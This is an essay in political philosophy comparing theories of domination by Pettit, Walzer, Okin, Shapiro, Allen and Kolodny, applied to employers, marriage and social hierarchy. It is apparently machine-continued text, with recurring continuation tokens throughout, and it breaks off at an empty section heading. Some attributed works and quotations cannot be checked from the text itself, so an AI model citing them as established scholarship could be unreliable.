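A standard that people must meet in every domain is easy to fail. If 95 per cent of people were secure in each of ten basic liberties, and gaps in one were unrelated to gaps in another, only about 60 per cent would be secure in all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With twenty liberties, it would be about 36 per cent. In reality, the same people tend to have several gaps, which would make these figures higher. But the figures could be much lower if a mugger's power over the people around him is enough to make them unfree. Almost anyone could meet a mugger in a park, so in that case there may be no free people anywhere.

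Gädeke avoids this because she holds that a mere opportunist dominates nobody. His power disappears when circumstances change, for instance when somebody who would intervene comes along. A robust power survives such changes because laws, norms and other people's behaviour sustain it. She imagines a society that tolerates or even encourages the mugging of women. A mugger there dominates the women he has noticed, but not the men, because he would be punished for robbing a man.

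On this view, even domination between two people involves others, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents. Daniel's power over Ruth depends on the bank clerk who asks for his signature and the border guard who won't let her cross without it, not on his being stronger or cleverer than she is. If Ruth divorced him, Gädeke would say that she was still subject to systemic domination, because the same norms would still disempower her. Pettit would say only that those norms exposed her to domination by a future husband.

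Gädeke therefore argues that to find domination we have to look at the norms behind an encounter, not just at the encounter itself. The same norms can apply to a woman at home, at work and in the street. Gädeke adds that a person can be dominated in one respect and dominate others elsewhere. Her example is a white female entrepreneur, and she does not suggest that the two cancel out. She says that having her own gun would not remove a woman's inferior standing to the mugger in the sexist society, because the norms would be unchanged. Similarly, Ruth can be an excellent manager, but that does not change the family law.

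Pettit still counts the mugger's temporary power over the victim as domination. Gädeke objects that this makes non-domination look like no more than a low probability of interference, since even the best institutions can only make muggings unlikely. But they agree on more than this objection suggests.

Gädeke accepts that the mugger compromises his victim's freedom of choice. Pettit says that free persons may differ in how far they suffer from crime, provided that they benefit equally from the same system of security. So both can hold that in a well-run country the victim remains a free person even at gunpoint. They still disagree about whether to call the mugger's hold over her "domination", but the choice between the three rules does not depend on that.

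Pettit's own answer to the worry that nobody is free is that security need only be adequate. In his 2026 paper, he says that people can pass the eyeball test without complete legal protection from one another. They may need no legal protection against trivial penalties, and the prospect of losing esteem or being ostracized may be enough to restrain a richer neighbour. The standard also covers only basic liberties, which are far fewer than all the choices a person can make. It doesn't cover the newspaper case, because reading a particular copy first is not a basic liberty.

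This deals with the cases of muggers and newspapers, but not with that of employers. Speech is a basic liberty, and losing one's job is not a trivial penalty. Where employers can dismiss people at will, and no social norm reliably stops them from doing so over political speech, republicans must say that a great many employees are not free persons. Pettit would probably accept this, since he wants a standard by which to criticise laws that allow such dismissals. Others may find it hard to believe that so many people with votes, savings and legal rights are unfree.

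Part of the difficulty is that "unfree" covers both Ruth and a slave. The intensity and extent of domination can show how far below the threshold a person is. Daniel's power over Ruth's travel may be as intense as a master's, but a master's power extends to nearly everything the slave does. A republican can say that neither Ruth nor the slave is a free person and also that the slave is much worse off.

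A more serious difficulty is where to put the threshold. Pettit says in a footnote that local standards determine what counts as a good reason for fear or deference. In a country where wives have always asked their husbands' permission, people may see Ruth's caution around Daniel as good manners and conclude that she passes. The threshold would then be lowest where domination is most firmly established. To avoid this, republicans would have to set it by what Daniel can do to her and what would stop him, regardless of what they and their neighbours are used to.

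## Should each sphere of life have its own standard?

Pettit judges Ruth's freedom to travel and Daniel's security at work by the same standard. The political theorist Michael Walzer doubted that one standard could fit such different things. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that medical care, public office, schooling, honours and money each have their own principle of fair distribution, and that people come to dominate others when they can use one of these goods to get the rest.

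Like republicans, Walzer hopes for a society with "no more masters, no more slaves" (quoted in Knoll 2019). In *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, Knoll argues that Walzer and Pettit mean the same thing by freedom. But Walzer pays more attention to the means of domination. He thinks people always dominate others through some good, such as land, capital, education, noble birth or state power.

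### Monopoly and dominance

In Walzer's terms, a person or group has a monopoly of a good if they hold it against all rivals. He uses "monopoly" loosely, so the rich can have a monopoly of money even though there are many of them. A good is dominant if having it lets people command a wide range of other goods.

Suppose the owner of the firm has a yacht and his employee has no boat. Walzer doesn't object to this if the owner made his money fairly in the market. He does object if the same money gets the owner's son into a university ahead of the employee's abler daughter, or gets the owner an operation ahead of sicker patients. He thinks university places should go to people with the interest and capacity to study, and medical care to people who need it, regardless of wealth.

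Walzer turns this into a general rule that nobody should receive a good *x* merely because they have some other good *y*, without regard to what *x* means. A politician who wins an election has more power than the candidate she defeated, and Walzer accepts this. He even calls democratic politics "a monopoly of politicians". But her office should not bring her better medical care, better schools for her children or business opportunities. As Reiner (2025) points out in *Walzer and Justice*, love is a good reason to start a romance, but giving someone a public office out of love is nepotism.

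A society has what Walzer calls complex equality if nobody's position in one sphere can undercut anybody's position in another. Its citizens are unequal within most spheres, but they are not "unequal generally".

Walzer contrasts this with simple equality, in which everyone has the same amount of some good. He thinks simple equality of money would not last, because people would soon trade their way back to inequality. According to Arneson's *Against "Complex Equality"* (1990), Walzer then argues that the state would have to monitor exchanges and redistribute frequently to keep money equal. A state strong enough to do that would attract anyone who wanted a monopoly of political power, so officials might come to dominate citizens in place of the rich.

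Making wealth more equal also may not change who gets the things money buys. Suppose the owner has a hundred times as much money as the employee, and both need a hospital's last bed, which is sold to the highest bidder. Reducing his advantage to 1.1 times does not get her the bed, because he can still outbid her. If the hospital instead gives beds to the sickest patients, she gets the bed whenever she is sicker than he is, even if he stays a hundred times richer.

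Walzer calls a ban of this kind a blocked exchange. He lists things that money should not be able to buy, including political power and welfare. One of his cases is George Pullman, the American manufacturer of railway carriages, who built a town around his factory. As the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin retells the story in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, Pullman tried to own his workers' lives as he owned the machines they worked at, and the courts helped to stop him. In Walzer's view, Pullman was entitled to succeed in the carriage business, but this did not entitle him to govern a town.

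Even with exchanges blocked, one group could lead in most spheres if its members were the best at everything. Walzer makes what Reiner describes as a "democratic wager" that intelligence, physical strength, artistic gifts, patience and compassion do not all go to the same people. Talent does not matter for some goods, such as medical care, where people only have to be ill to qualify.

### Who decides what a good means?

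Walzer's rule depends on knowing what each good means to the people who share it. In his review, Dworkin argued that they often disagree, and that when they do, justice cannot mean following their shared understanding. His main example was American medical care, where the government paid for some research and some care of the old and the poor, while the rich bought much better care for themselves. Walzer inferred that medicine belongs to the sphere of need. Dworkin later replied that one could as easily infer that it belongs to the market, with a few mistaken exceptions, or that the existing mixture is itself the principle.

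Walzer and Dworkin debated this problem in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books that July. Walzer said that a social critic works like a judge in a hard case, who looks for the principles underlying a legal tradition, and he credited Dworkin with the best description of how such a judge reasons. Dworkin answered that Walzer had left out the last step, in which the judge chooses the interpretation closest to abstract justice when several fit the record. Walzer can't take that step, because he does not think there is a standard of justice independent of a society's understandings.

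Reiner offers a better defence. He argues that Walzer need only claim that Americans share a deeper commitment to long life and the avoidance of suffering, even if they disagree about health insurance. Care according to need is supposed to follow from this commitment. An opponent then has to show either that Americans lack it or that it is compatible with selling medical care. This advances the argument but doesn't settle it, because a defender of markets can reply that markets help people live longer.

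Shared understandings can have practical force even when they are disputed. In *Defending the Medical Sphere*, Trappenburg (2025) argues that the principle of medical care according to need survived the spread of markets between the 1980s and the early 2000s, and that Walzer's book helped to preserve it. The rule that doctors should not advertise did not survive. *The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) offers a different solution, in which citizens settle the boundaries between spheres to achieve complex equality. The meanings of goods would then no longer decide everything, because citizens could ask which boundary would leave them more equal.

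Ruth would have reason to prefer the second approach. In her country, a wife's need for her husband's signature may be part of what most people understand by marriage. Dworkin claimed that Walzer would have to call even a caste system just wherever tradition accepts it. Walzer said this was a very partial account of his views, and he has always insisted that critics can use a society's own principles against its practices. But Reiner reports that some of Walzer's critics think shared understandings are often a product of domination. If husbands had most of the say in what marriage means in her country, Ruth will want to be able to appeal to something other than that shared understanding.

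### Gender in every sphere

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin saw a different problem with separating the spheres. Her main argument is in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). *On Women, Marriage, Family, and the Traditions of Political Thought*, a review essay on the book, takes from it the point that gender is the prime form of dominance across all spheres of life. Boys and girls learn their roles in the family and take them into public life. Women's work at home limits what they can do outside it, and political decisions shape what happens at home.

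The case of two equally good lawyers who marry and have a child is awkward for Walzer. She does most of the child care. Their firm promotes whoever has done the most work for clients, so it promotes him. Nobody has bribed anyone, so there is no exchange to block, and the firm has used a criterion that seems to belong to its own sphere. Yet the arrangement at home has decided who gets ahead at work, and his larger salary will probably give them a reason to keep that arrangement.

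Walzer's rule forbids the firm from promoting a man merely because he is a man, and he counts "birth and blood" among the means of domination. But this rule doesn't help the wife in this case. To help her, the couple would have to divide the child care differently, or the firm would have to change what it rewards.

Okin also thought that the family affects how much people value different kinds of work. In the Los Angeles Times' *Political Theorist Homes In on Justice Within the Family*, she observed that corporations pay some administrators 10 or 20 times what day-care teachers earn, although looking after very small children is important and takes an uncommon talent. She traced the difference to inequality within the traditional family. If she is right, even a market that operates by its own rules can reproduce inequality that began in the family.

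Okin (1995), in *Politics and the Complex Inequalities of Gender*, uses Walzer's idea of complex equality as a tool for feminist criticism, and suggests that more women would hold political office if the family did not dominate the other spheres of their lives. She keeps Walzer's theory but amends it substantially. His most familiar examples are of money or office crossing a boundary between spheres. Okin adds a case in which responsibilities at home keep a woman from competing in other spheres, and a ban on buying and selling would not relieve her of them.

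### What a boundary can protect

Some injustices affect only the sphere in which they occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Reproduction and the Family*, most philosophers who defended public justice treated the family as a separate realm that needed protection from the state, and either justified or ignored private power within it. John Stuart Mill was an exception. He argued that inequality in the family was incompatible with women's equality in the wider world, partly because it taught boys to worship themselves.

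The political scientist Ian Shapiro uses the law of marriage to argue against Walzer. In *Sobre la no-dominación*, the Spanish version of his essay *On Non-Domination*, Shapiro (2012) recalls that as late as the 1950s most American states did not recognise rape within marriage as a crime. Husbands were also immune from civil claims by their wives for assault. The women's movement changed this by attacking the values that defined marriage, using egalitarian values from outside the family, rather than by separating the family further from the rest of life. Shapiro concludes that crossing boundaries between spheres is neither the only source of domination nor the main one, and that it sometimes helps to end domination.

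Walzer could reply that these husbands did cross a boundary between spheres. A community owes physical security to all its members, and the law let a man's position in the family undercut his wife's claim to it. The reply is fair, but if we can redescribe every serious abuse inside a sphere as an invasion from another one, the rule against invasions no longer helps us find abuse.

Walzer's account of power itself has a related gap. He claims that complex equality makes domination impossible. Suppose, however, that Ruth appoints and dismisses people strictly on merit, and that her job gets her nothing outside the firm. Every job goes to the right person, and no good has crossed a boundary. But Daniel still depends on her continuing to behave this way. Knoll makes the same criticism of Walzer's treatment of government. Even if officials distributed every good according to its meaning, they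 could still have arbitrary power over citizens, and Walzer does not explain how to restrain them. This omission is serious because he relies on political power to guard all the boundaries.

Knoll thinks Pettit's constitutional checks can fill the gap in Walzer's theory, and that Walzer can give Pettit an account of the goods people use to dominate one another. Combining the two is attractive, but it means accepting that distributing goods properly is not enough for non-domination.

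### Shapiro and basic interests

Shapiro's own theory starts from particular relationships. He regards domination as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, one whose instances share overlapping features but don't all fit a single definition. Alex Sager explains in a review of Shapiro's *Politics against Domination* (2016) that these instances involve an illicit use of power to control other people's choices and an avoidable loss of freedom caused by people.

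For Shapiro, domination is worst when it threatens people's basic interests, which are the security, nutrition, health and education they need to become and live as normal adults. These interests include whatever a person needs to function in the economy and in a democracy. Someone who controls what another person needs for these purposes has power over that person.

Shapiro compares a wife who would lose millions in a divorce because of a prenuptial agreement with one who would be left destitute. Both husbands may be in a position to dominate, but the second wife's case matters more because she could lose what she needs to live. Similarly, if an owner can dismiss either of two employees on identical contracts, the one who relies on the job to insure a sick child has far more to fear than the one who has savings and public health insurance.

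The remedies depend on the relationship. Shapiro asks whether a hierarchy is avoidable, whether its members chose it and whether it tends to end by itself, as a teacher's authority over a pupil normally does. He does not want to abolish hierarchy in schools, firms, families or churches, because people do valuable things there besides exercising power. He argues that people in every domain should be able to take part in decisions and oppose them, but that the protections should be stricter where basic interests are at stake.

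A remedy can also come from outside the domain. If the state pays for health insurance, an employee can leave her job and a wife can leave her husband without losing medical care. Shapiro prefers generous public benefits like this to close supervision of workplaces and homes, though he thinks such supervision is justified where benefits are poor.

Shapiro agrees with Walzer that using the resources of one sphere to gain influence in another can be a form of domination. But he complains that Walzer says little about how to keep the boundaries between spheres strong, and nothing about how to settle disagreements over which goods belong where. Shapiro would let the people involved settle these disagreements by debating them under democratic rules.

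Shapiro disagrees with Pettit about what counts as domination and what to do about it. He thinks an unused capacity is only potential domination. To support this view, he imagines a playground bully who could hit any of the smaller children but is known to hit only the black ones, and he doubts that the bully dominates the rest. In practice he is closer to Pettit than this suggests, because he agrees that institutions often need to control the capacity itself.

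He also criticises Pettit's *Republicanism* for measuring domination by its extent and intensity without saying which choices matter most. Pettit's list of basic liberties now partly answers this, but it does not settle whether losing one's medical care is worse than losing one's freedom to speak.

Pettit favours the separation of powers, judicial review and supermajority requirements, while Shapiro prefers competitive elections and majority rule. Shapiro argues that vetoes protect the status quo and mostly help people who already have the resources to use them. This empirical claim could be true in some countries and false in others.

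Sager worries that the theory is imprecise outside particular contexts, because it is unclear what domination by governments, corporations and patriarchy have in common. The theory also relies heavily on the word "illicit". Still, Shapiro partially answers whether each sphere needs its own standard. He uses basic interests to decide how serious a case is in any domain, and he lets the remedy vary.

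### Allen's difference without domination

In *Justice by Means of Democracy*, the political philosopher Danielle Allen (2023) proposes a principle for all domains, which she calls "difference without domination". It leaves room for people to differ but, according to Commonweal, forbids any social distinction that leaves some people at the mercy of others. Allen argues for a liberalism in which people share power across politics, the economy and society, so that no group monopolizes power in any of them.

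Allen is stricter than Walzer about what may happen inside a sphere. Walzer can accept a few persuasive politicians holding most of the political power, provided they don't use it to get other things. Allen also wants people to share power within politics. She treats political equality as a principle of justice in its own right, and says that a just society may not sacrifice political liberties for other goods.

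The principle allows people to differ. They can join different churches, earn different incomes and form clubs that not everyone would want to join. A difference becomes objectionable when it puts some people under the control of others, for instance if a business career requires membership in a club that women cannot join.

Most clubs are not like that, and The Dispatch's *Justice by Association* argues that Allen would give up too much freedom of association. Its example is the Jaycees, an American civic organisation that once refused women full membership. The reviewer would let the state intervene in the rare cases where a private group has an economic or social monopoly, but doubts that the Jaycees had one in the 1980s. For religious groups that require members to pool their property, the reviewer suggests that the state could subsidise the cost of leaving. Shapiro also wants to make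 it easier to leave, but that does not help someone who wants to stay in her church and have a say in running it.

### Persistence and containment

Walzer would accept the persistence claim in most cases. If an owner and an employee have equal votes, the owner's money can still buy whatever it could before. Money is a partial exception because it is a dominant good, so equalising it would reduce domination in several spheres at once, at least until people traded their way back to inequality. Walzer thinks the containment claim is false of existing societies, where the rich can turn money into education and political power. It would be only roughly true even in the society he wants to bring about, since he admits that what happens in one sphere affects the others.

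Okin would reject the containment claim most firmly in the case of the family. She would also question whether the equality is real in cases where domination supposedly persists despite it. Men and women may have the same right to stand for parliament, but if women have much less time to campaign, they are not yet equals in politics.

Marriage law is a good example for Shapiro of how domination can persist after people gain political equality. American women won the vote nationally in 1920, but decades later husbands could still rape their wives with impunity in most states. Women did use politics to change the law, but winning the vote did not change it automatically. Shapiro has no general view about containment. Where an employer and a husband both have power over a woman because she needs medical care, public insurance reduces the power of both without making her the equal of either.

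Allen expects gains to spread as well as losses. Hudson's *Justice by Means of Democracy* quotes a passage from her book in which she hopes that habits of non-domination in everyday life will start a "virtuous cycle" linking the political, social and economic domains. She would therefore deny that domination stays in one place, and might add that the persistence claim is truer in the short run than the long run. But she does not rely on political equality to free people at work or in their associations, so she asks for non-domination there too.

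## Does equal citizenship make inequality at work or at home acceptable?

Walzer, Okin, Shapiro and Allen mostly ask whether people can use power in one sphere to get power in another. The philosopher Niko Kolodny's work suggests that if two people are equals in one relationship, this might also change how objectionable an inequality between them is in another, even though neither has gained or lost any power. The persistence claim could then be true but matter much less than republicans think. The owner could still dismiss his employee for what she says, but because they are equal citizens, she would have less reason to complain, or perhaps none.

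### Claims against inferiority

In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that everyone has a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. Philosophers usually rely only on two other kinds of claim: that others make our lives better when this doesn't burden them too much, and that they not interfere with our bodies and perhaps our property. Wilson's (2024) review, also titled *The Pecking Order*, explains why Kolodny thinks these are not enough. A state could improve everyone's situation as much as they could ask, and use force only as a justified defence. Its subjects would have neither kind of complaint, yet most of us would still want someone to justify its power over them. Kolodny thinks this is because a state places some people above others.

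In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) objects that Kolodny bases claims to improvement on familiar interests, such as living a flourishing life, but never says what interest a claim against inferiority protects.

Pettit sorts the inequalities Kolodny has in mind into three forms, all of which exist between the owner and his employee. He can dismiss her, so he has dominating power over her. He also has more power than she does over other people, since the mayor returns his calls and not hers. People in town treat him with more courtesy and are quicker to serve his interests, though he has done nothing to merit it.

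Kolodny holds that an inequality of this kind becomes subordination only if the people involved register it in some way. The stronger party may exercise his power, or he may endorse it, for example by accepting presents from people who want to placate him. The weaker party may submit to it by fearing what he might do or feeling grateful that he hasn't done it. A slave who never learns that she has a master would be dominated on Pettit's view, but Kolodny would not count her as subordinated.

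Kolodny also holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superior or inferior. He repeats this in a reply to critics, *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025), and adds that any objection to a social structure must ultimately belong to some individual. A company therefore cannot subordinate its staff, although its managers can. Pettit accepts that it makes little sense to rank a person below a company, but he thinks a company can dominate her, because it can decide to interfere with her.

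### What tempers an inequality

Most inequalities of power are nothing like slavery or caste, Kolodny's models of subordination at its worst. He explains the difference with tempering factors, features of a relationship that make an inequality less objectionable or not objectionable at all. The inequality may be brief, hold only in one setting, or allow the stronger party to demand only certain things. The weaker party may be able to leave. The two may also "stand as equals" in "some other recognized relationship", in words Wilson quotes from the book. Pettit describes this as a deeper egalitarian relationship.

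The flight attendant and teacher examples below come from *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025), and the other examples are added for illustration.

| Tempering factor | Example | Effect on the power itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodic | A stranger who directs traffic after an accident | It soon ends |
| Limited context | A flight attendant and the passengers | It stops when they leave the plane |
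| Limited content | A teacher and the students | It covers only some demands |
| Escapable | A job that is easy to leave | The weaker party can end it |
| Egalitarian relationship | Two friends, one of whom conducts the other's orchestra | None |

A republican can accept most of the factors in this table, because a power that ends soon, covers little or depends on the other person staying is a smaller power, and Pettit already says that domination comes in degrees. The egalitarian relationship is the only factor that could make an inequality acceptable without reducing the power, so only that factor could undermine the persistence claim.

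Pettit mentions this question in his 2026 paper but doesn't answer it directly. His definitions imply an answer, though. An owner dominates an employee if he can interfere at will in one of her basic liberties, and the definition makes no exception for people who are equals in some other way. Their friendship or equal citizenship would end the domination only if it prevented him from interfering. If it only made him less inclined to interfere, he would still dominate her, as a kindly master would.

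Suppose the owner and the employee are old friends who play in the same amateur orchestra, which he conducts. When he tells her to play more quietly, she has to do it, and nobody would think she had a complaint. The same would be true if he were a stranger, because a conductor only decides how she plays for two hours a week. To see what the friendship changes, suppose he has more power and can also dismiss her from her job at will. The friendship makes this less insulting, since he plainly doesn't look down on her, but it doesn't make her much safer. His power over her job also gives her a reason to keep up the friendship that has nothing to do with liking him.

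Wilson gives a reason to expect more from equal relationships. The regard and courtesy in them assure each person that the other will not try to subordinate her. Years of such treatment are good grounds for confidence, and most people would rather depend on an old friend than on a stranger. But this assurance is evidence about what the friend will want to do, while a republican asks what would happen if the friend's wishes changed.

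So a deeper equality, such as equal citizenship, seems to reduce the insult of an inequality much more than the danger. How much it improves an unequal relationship depends on whether the weaker person is complaining about the insult or the danger.

Conversely, greater power in an independent domain can subordinate someone without dominating her. Suppose the employee retires on a secure pension, and the owner can no longer do anything to her. He still decides who else in town gets a job, and the council still follows his advice. Pettit would say that he has stopped dominating her, unless he can get the council or her neighbours to interfere with her. Kolodny can say that she may still be the owner's inferior, because he has so much more power than she has over the people they both live among. The persistence claim is only about domination, so it leaves out inequalities that matter to anyone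 who shares Kolodny's concern.

### The wage worker with a vote

Many American labour republicans of the nineteenth century knew this problem at first hand because they were wage workers who could vote. On Gourevitch's reading, they objected both to having to work for an employer and to having to obey him in the workshop. The Knights of Labor, the largest American labour organisation of the 1880s, wanted to replace wage labour with workshops that the workers owned together. They did not think the vote made up for dependence at work, and they worried that people who spent their days under a master would lose the independence that a republic needs in its citizens. This worry was reasonable at the time, because American states only began to adopt the secret ballot in 1888, and before then an employer could often find out how his men had voted.

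The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson revived their complaint in *Private Government* (2017). Cetty quotes her definition of private government as "government that has arbitrary, unaccountable power over those it governs". Anderson also wrote the preface to *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. In it she says that American law makes employers the dictators of their workplaces and gives them power over what employees do off duty. According to American Affairs, she describes employers who may search people without suspicion, forbid certain topics of conversation and punish employees for their consensual sex lives.

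Tempering does little for an employee in this position. She works for the owner for years, so his power over her is not episodic. It also extends to her life outside work, including what she says about the government. Unless she can easily leave, only her equal citizenship is left to temper the inequality.

Kolodny, who wrote one of the responses printed in Anderson's book, doesn't seem to think that equal citizenship makes inequality at work acceptable. *Private Authoritarianism* (2019) quotes his contrast between an ideal state, whose laws are "democratic", and McDonald's, whose laws are "oligarchic". He objects to the company's rules because they put the worker on an unequal footing with other people. McDonald's workers already have votes as citizens, so if equal citizenship were enough to make that inequality acceptable, he would have no reason to object. He also thinks that the state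 should provide employment protections. A defense of the owner based on his theory would therefore have to go further than he does.

Kolodny argues that equality at a higher level of decision-making can temper inequality at a lower one, if the higher level controls the lower. He uses this principle, which he calls Downward Equalization, to explain why citizens need not be inferior to officials whom they jointly control. The idea could extend to firms. If voters pass a law that allows dismissal only for misconduct or redundancy, and a tribunal enforces it, the owner's power is subject to control by an electorate in which the employee has as much say as the owner.

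On this version, citizenship tempers the inequality only where citizens have actually used it to control the owner. Even real control may not be enough if he keeps a great deal of discretion. Sharp raises the case of a million bondsmen who vote for their next master, and says that choosing him would do little to temper their servitude. (Sharp adds that this is partly unfair to Kolodny, who also wants frequent elections and officials with no more discretion than their job requires.)

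Tempering works much better in a firm where managers may give orders only about the work, a tribunal reviews dismissals, and employees elect some members of the board, as they do in large German companies. Anderson admires the German system, but she does not endorse full workplace democracy, for the practical reason that she thinks firms differ from states in too many ways. Employees in such a firm still take orders, but a reader who finds nothing wrong with this need not choose between Kolodny and Pettit, because the same arrangements temper the hierarchy and check the managers' power.

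Limits on content, however, can protect people less than they seem to. Lazar (2021) discusses a manager who can tell an employee to wear trousers instead of jeans, and a landlord who can tell a tenant to cut the grass every week. Neither power threatens serious harm by itself, but Lazar argues that some powers like these are important forms of domination. One reason to agree is that limiting what a manager may demand does not limit how he may punish refusal. If he can fire an employee for wearing jeans, she has a strong reason to obey even this minor demand.

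### She can always leave

Defenders of the employment contract have a simpler reply, which doesn't depend on the vote. *Exit and Voice* (Econlib, 2012) argues against Anderson that the great merit of economic relations is that people can leave them. Those who dislike how Wal-Mart treats its staff can work for Costco, which treats its staff differently. The argument is serious because an employee can resign this afternoon without persuading anybody, whereas her vote is one among millions and the new law she wants may never pass.

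How much protection this gives her depends on what leaving would cost and where she could go. Suppose her job is worth *v* to her, the owner introduces a ban on political speech that costs her *d*, the best job elsewhere is worth *w*, and moving costs *c*. She will do better by leaving only if

*w* − *c* > *v* − *d*.

Suppose *v* is 100, *d* is 10 and *w* is 98. If moving costs 20, she gets 78 by leaving and 90 by staying, so she stays and keeps quiet. The owner could impose burdens of up to 22 before she would gain by leaving. If moving costs only 5, she gets 93 by leaving, so she will leave if he imposes the ban.

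She would also lose 22 if he dismissed her before introducing any ban, since she would go from a job worth 100 to one worth 98 and pay 20 to move. With cheaper moving, she would lose only 7. Easy exit therefore limits what he can make her put up with and makes his threats less frightening. Pettit can welcome easy exit because the less she would lose by being dismissed, the closer dismissal comes to a trivial penalty. Republicans and defenders of the market disagree less about the value of exit than about who has it. Cetty reports Anderson's view that it is a real option for only a small minority of workers.

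The argument is weaker if every firm in town has the same ban. Her best other job is then worth 88, so she would be worse off leaving a job worth 90 even if moving cost nothing. She could change employers, but she would still be subject to the ban. American Affairs reports Anderson's remark that a worker who emigrates from one firm finds a landscape of competing dictatorships. *Private Authoritarianism* quotes her as saying that workers can quit any given employer but "cannot opt out of the wage labor system". Labour republicans make the same structural complaint.

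An Econlib writer says that if someone works at Wal-Mart because she has no other choice, that is her problem, not Wal-Mart's. Wal-Mart may not be to blame for her lack of choices, but this does not show that it lacks power over her. She can still complain to the state, which could improve her choices.

A related reply is that the worker agreed to the terms, so if her contract lets the owner dismiss her for any reason, he takes nothing she was entitled to keep when he does so. Philosophy Break quotes Anderson's answer: "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself." A worker who picks the best of several bad jobs has consented to that job, but not to the state of the labour market that left her with those options.

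Kolodny has used the point about entitlement against republicans, though not to defend employers. In his Car Wash case, a boss threatens to fire an employee unless he washes the boss's car. Kolodny thinks this is objectionable but not interference, because the boss leaves the employee no worse off than he was entitled to be. He concludes that Pettit's definition is too narrow. Icardi answers that the employee had the option of keeping his job without washing the car, and the boss has taken it away with a credible threat. Icardi's is surely the better reading of Pettit, who counts replacing an option as interference whether or not anyone had a right to it.

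Icardi raises a harder case, in which an employer offers terrible pay and conditions to someone out of work. The offer adds an option, so Pettit can't call it interference. Kolodny may not be able to object either, because the two have only just met, the employer can't yet order the jobseeker to do anything, and the jobseeker can refuse. Tempering factors like these can make a relationship look acceptable when it begins, even though hardly any of them will remain once it is under way.

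### The wife under equal law

In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit uses their marriage to criticise Kolodny. He argues that if Torvald is entirely well disposed towards Nora, and perhaps even regrets his legal power, that is enough to solve a problem of subordination, but ending domination requires a change in the law, whatever Torvald feels.

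Pettit's criticism is a little too quick, because Kolodny gives three ways in which greater power can become subordination, and any one of them is enough. Torvald can refuse to use his power and wish he didn't have it, but if Nora is still anxious about what he might do, or grateful for his restraint, she has submitted in Kolodny's sense. Both of them would need the right attitudes. A weaker version of the criticism still holds, since two people with the right attitudes could end the subordination while the law stayed the same. Pettit also finds it odd that Kolodny's view gives Nora a duty, or at least a good moral reason, to cultivate indifference or defiance, and that she could be to blame if she failed. Kolodny wants the state to protect spouses, but his view relies less on the law than Pettit's does.

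Now suppose that the law treats Nora and Torvald as equals. She can vote, own property, take a job, prosecute him for assault and divorce him. These rights help her a great deal, but most of them help her inside the marriage. The right to divorce makes his power easier to escape, and the law of assault takes some of it away. Because these changes are in the domain where he had power over her, they do not show that equality in one domain tempers inequality in another. Her vote is outside that domain, but if she had gained nothing else, Torvald would have kept every power he had at home.

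The same goes for other kinds of standing outside the home. Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, observes that in some patriarchal societies, wealthy men's wives are highly esteemed and others take their interests seriously, yet they are powerless in relation to their husbands. Anderson also responds to the defense of such marriages as contracts by pointing out that many societies whose laws give husbands great control over their wives also require the bride's consent for a valid marriage. Her consent determines who will have power over her, but not how much power he will have.

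Even under equal law, Nora may still be exposed to Torvald's power if she gave up her job ten years ago and he earns all their money. She has the right to leave him, but as with the employee, it protects her only so far as she can afford to use it. If a divorce would leave her with a fair share of their property and a good chance of work, his control of the bank account is just a division of labour, and it matters a good deal that each regards the other as an equal. Tempering is a good account of this marriage. If a divorce would leave her destitute, his control of the account gives him power over almost everything she does, and their equality before the law may seem to her mostly a formality. The extent to which easier divorce changes how husbands behave is an empirical question.

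### Free in law, despised in practice

A person can be an equal citizen, have no master and still meet hostility wherever she goes. Alan Coffee's *Two Spheres of Domination* (2015) examines this problem through the writings of Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century English feminist, and Frederick Douglass, the American abolitionist who had escaped from slavery. Wollstonecraft thought that prejudices about women, and an education that taught them to please, would keep them dependent even where the law did not. Douglass wrote after the Civil War that the freed slave no longer had an individual master but had become the slave of society. Coffee argues that law is not enough for republican freedom, because social norms are a second sphere in which people can be dominated.

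Equal citizenship does very little to temper inequality that comes from the attitudes of a whole society. Nobody can easily escape those attitudes, which extend beyond any one setting and can also damage equal citizenship itself. A freedman was his employer's equal under the statute and had the right to sue if the employer cheated him, but that right was worth very little if the jury consisted of the employer's friends and no white witness would speak against him.

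Pettit can account for much of this. An employer who can cheat the freedman because he knows no jury will stop him has unchecked power over the freedman, and hostile norms help give him that power. But in other cases nobody dominates. Kolodny imagines a society without taxis in which private drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never pick up black ones. A driver who passes a black hitchhiker is not interfering with her, since she never had the option of riding in his car. The white hitchhikers have no power over her either, but they can get more from the drivers than she can. Kolodny counts this as inferiority because they have more power than she does. He thinks it strains the word "domination" to use it where nobody can be said to dominate.

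In another of Kolodny's cases, the announced punishments for assaulting white people are more severe than those for assaulting black people, but both deter equally well. Everybody is equally safe, so republicans would have trouble showing that the difference involves domination. Kolodny objects to it as an inequality of regard.

Anderson uses "domination" more freely. She says property owners, police officers and the officials who run shelters and public toilets collectively dominate homeless people. Each imposes a small restriction, but together they leave a homeless person with almost nowhere to sleep or wash. If domination needs an agent who can decide to interfere, as Pettit holds, there may be many dominators, each with power over one doorway or bench, but none with power over the homeless person's whole life. Giving him a vote would not open any of those places to him, and even if every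 official treated him courteously, he would still need somebody's permission to lie down.

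## How far does power in one domain turn into power in another?

Conversion is the use of an advantage in one domain to gain power in another. If enough homeless people vote, the council may open a shelter, and those voters will have used what political power they have to become less dependent on other people's permission elsewhere. A rich man also converts an advantage when he pays for a politician's campaign and gets the planning decision he wants.

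An owner's power to dismiss an employee for her opinions covers her speech from the start, so it is not a case of power in one domain turning into power in another. Walzer called money a dominant good because it converts so easily into other goods. How easily it converts is an empirical question, which social scientists have studied in city government, marriages and labour markets.

### Who governed New Haven?

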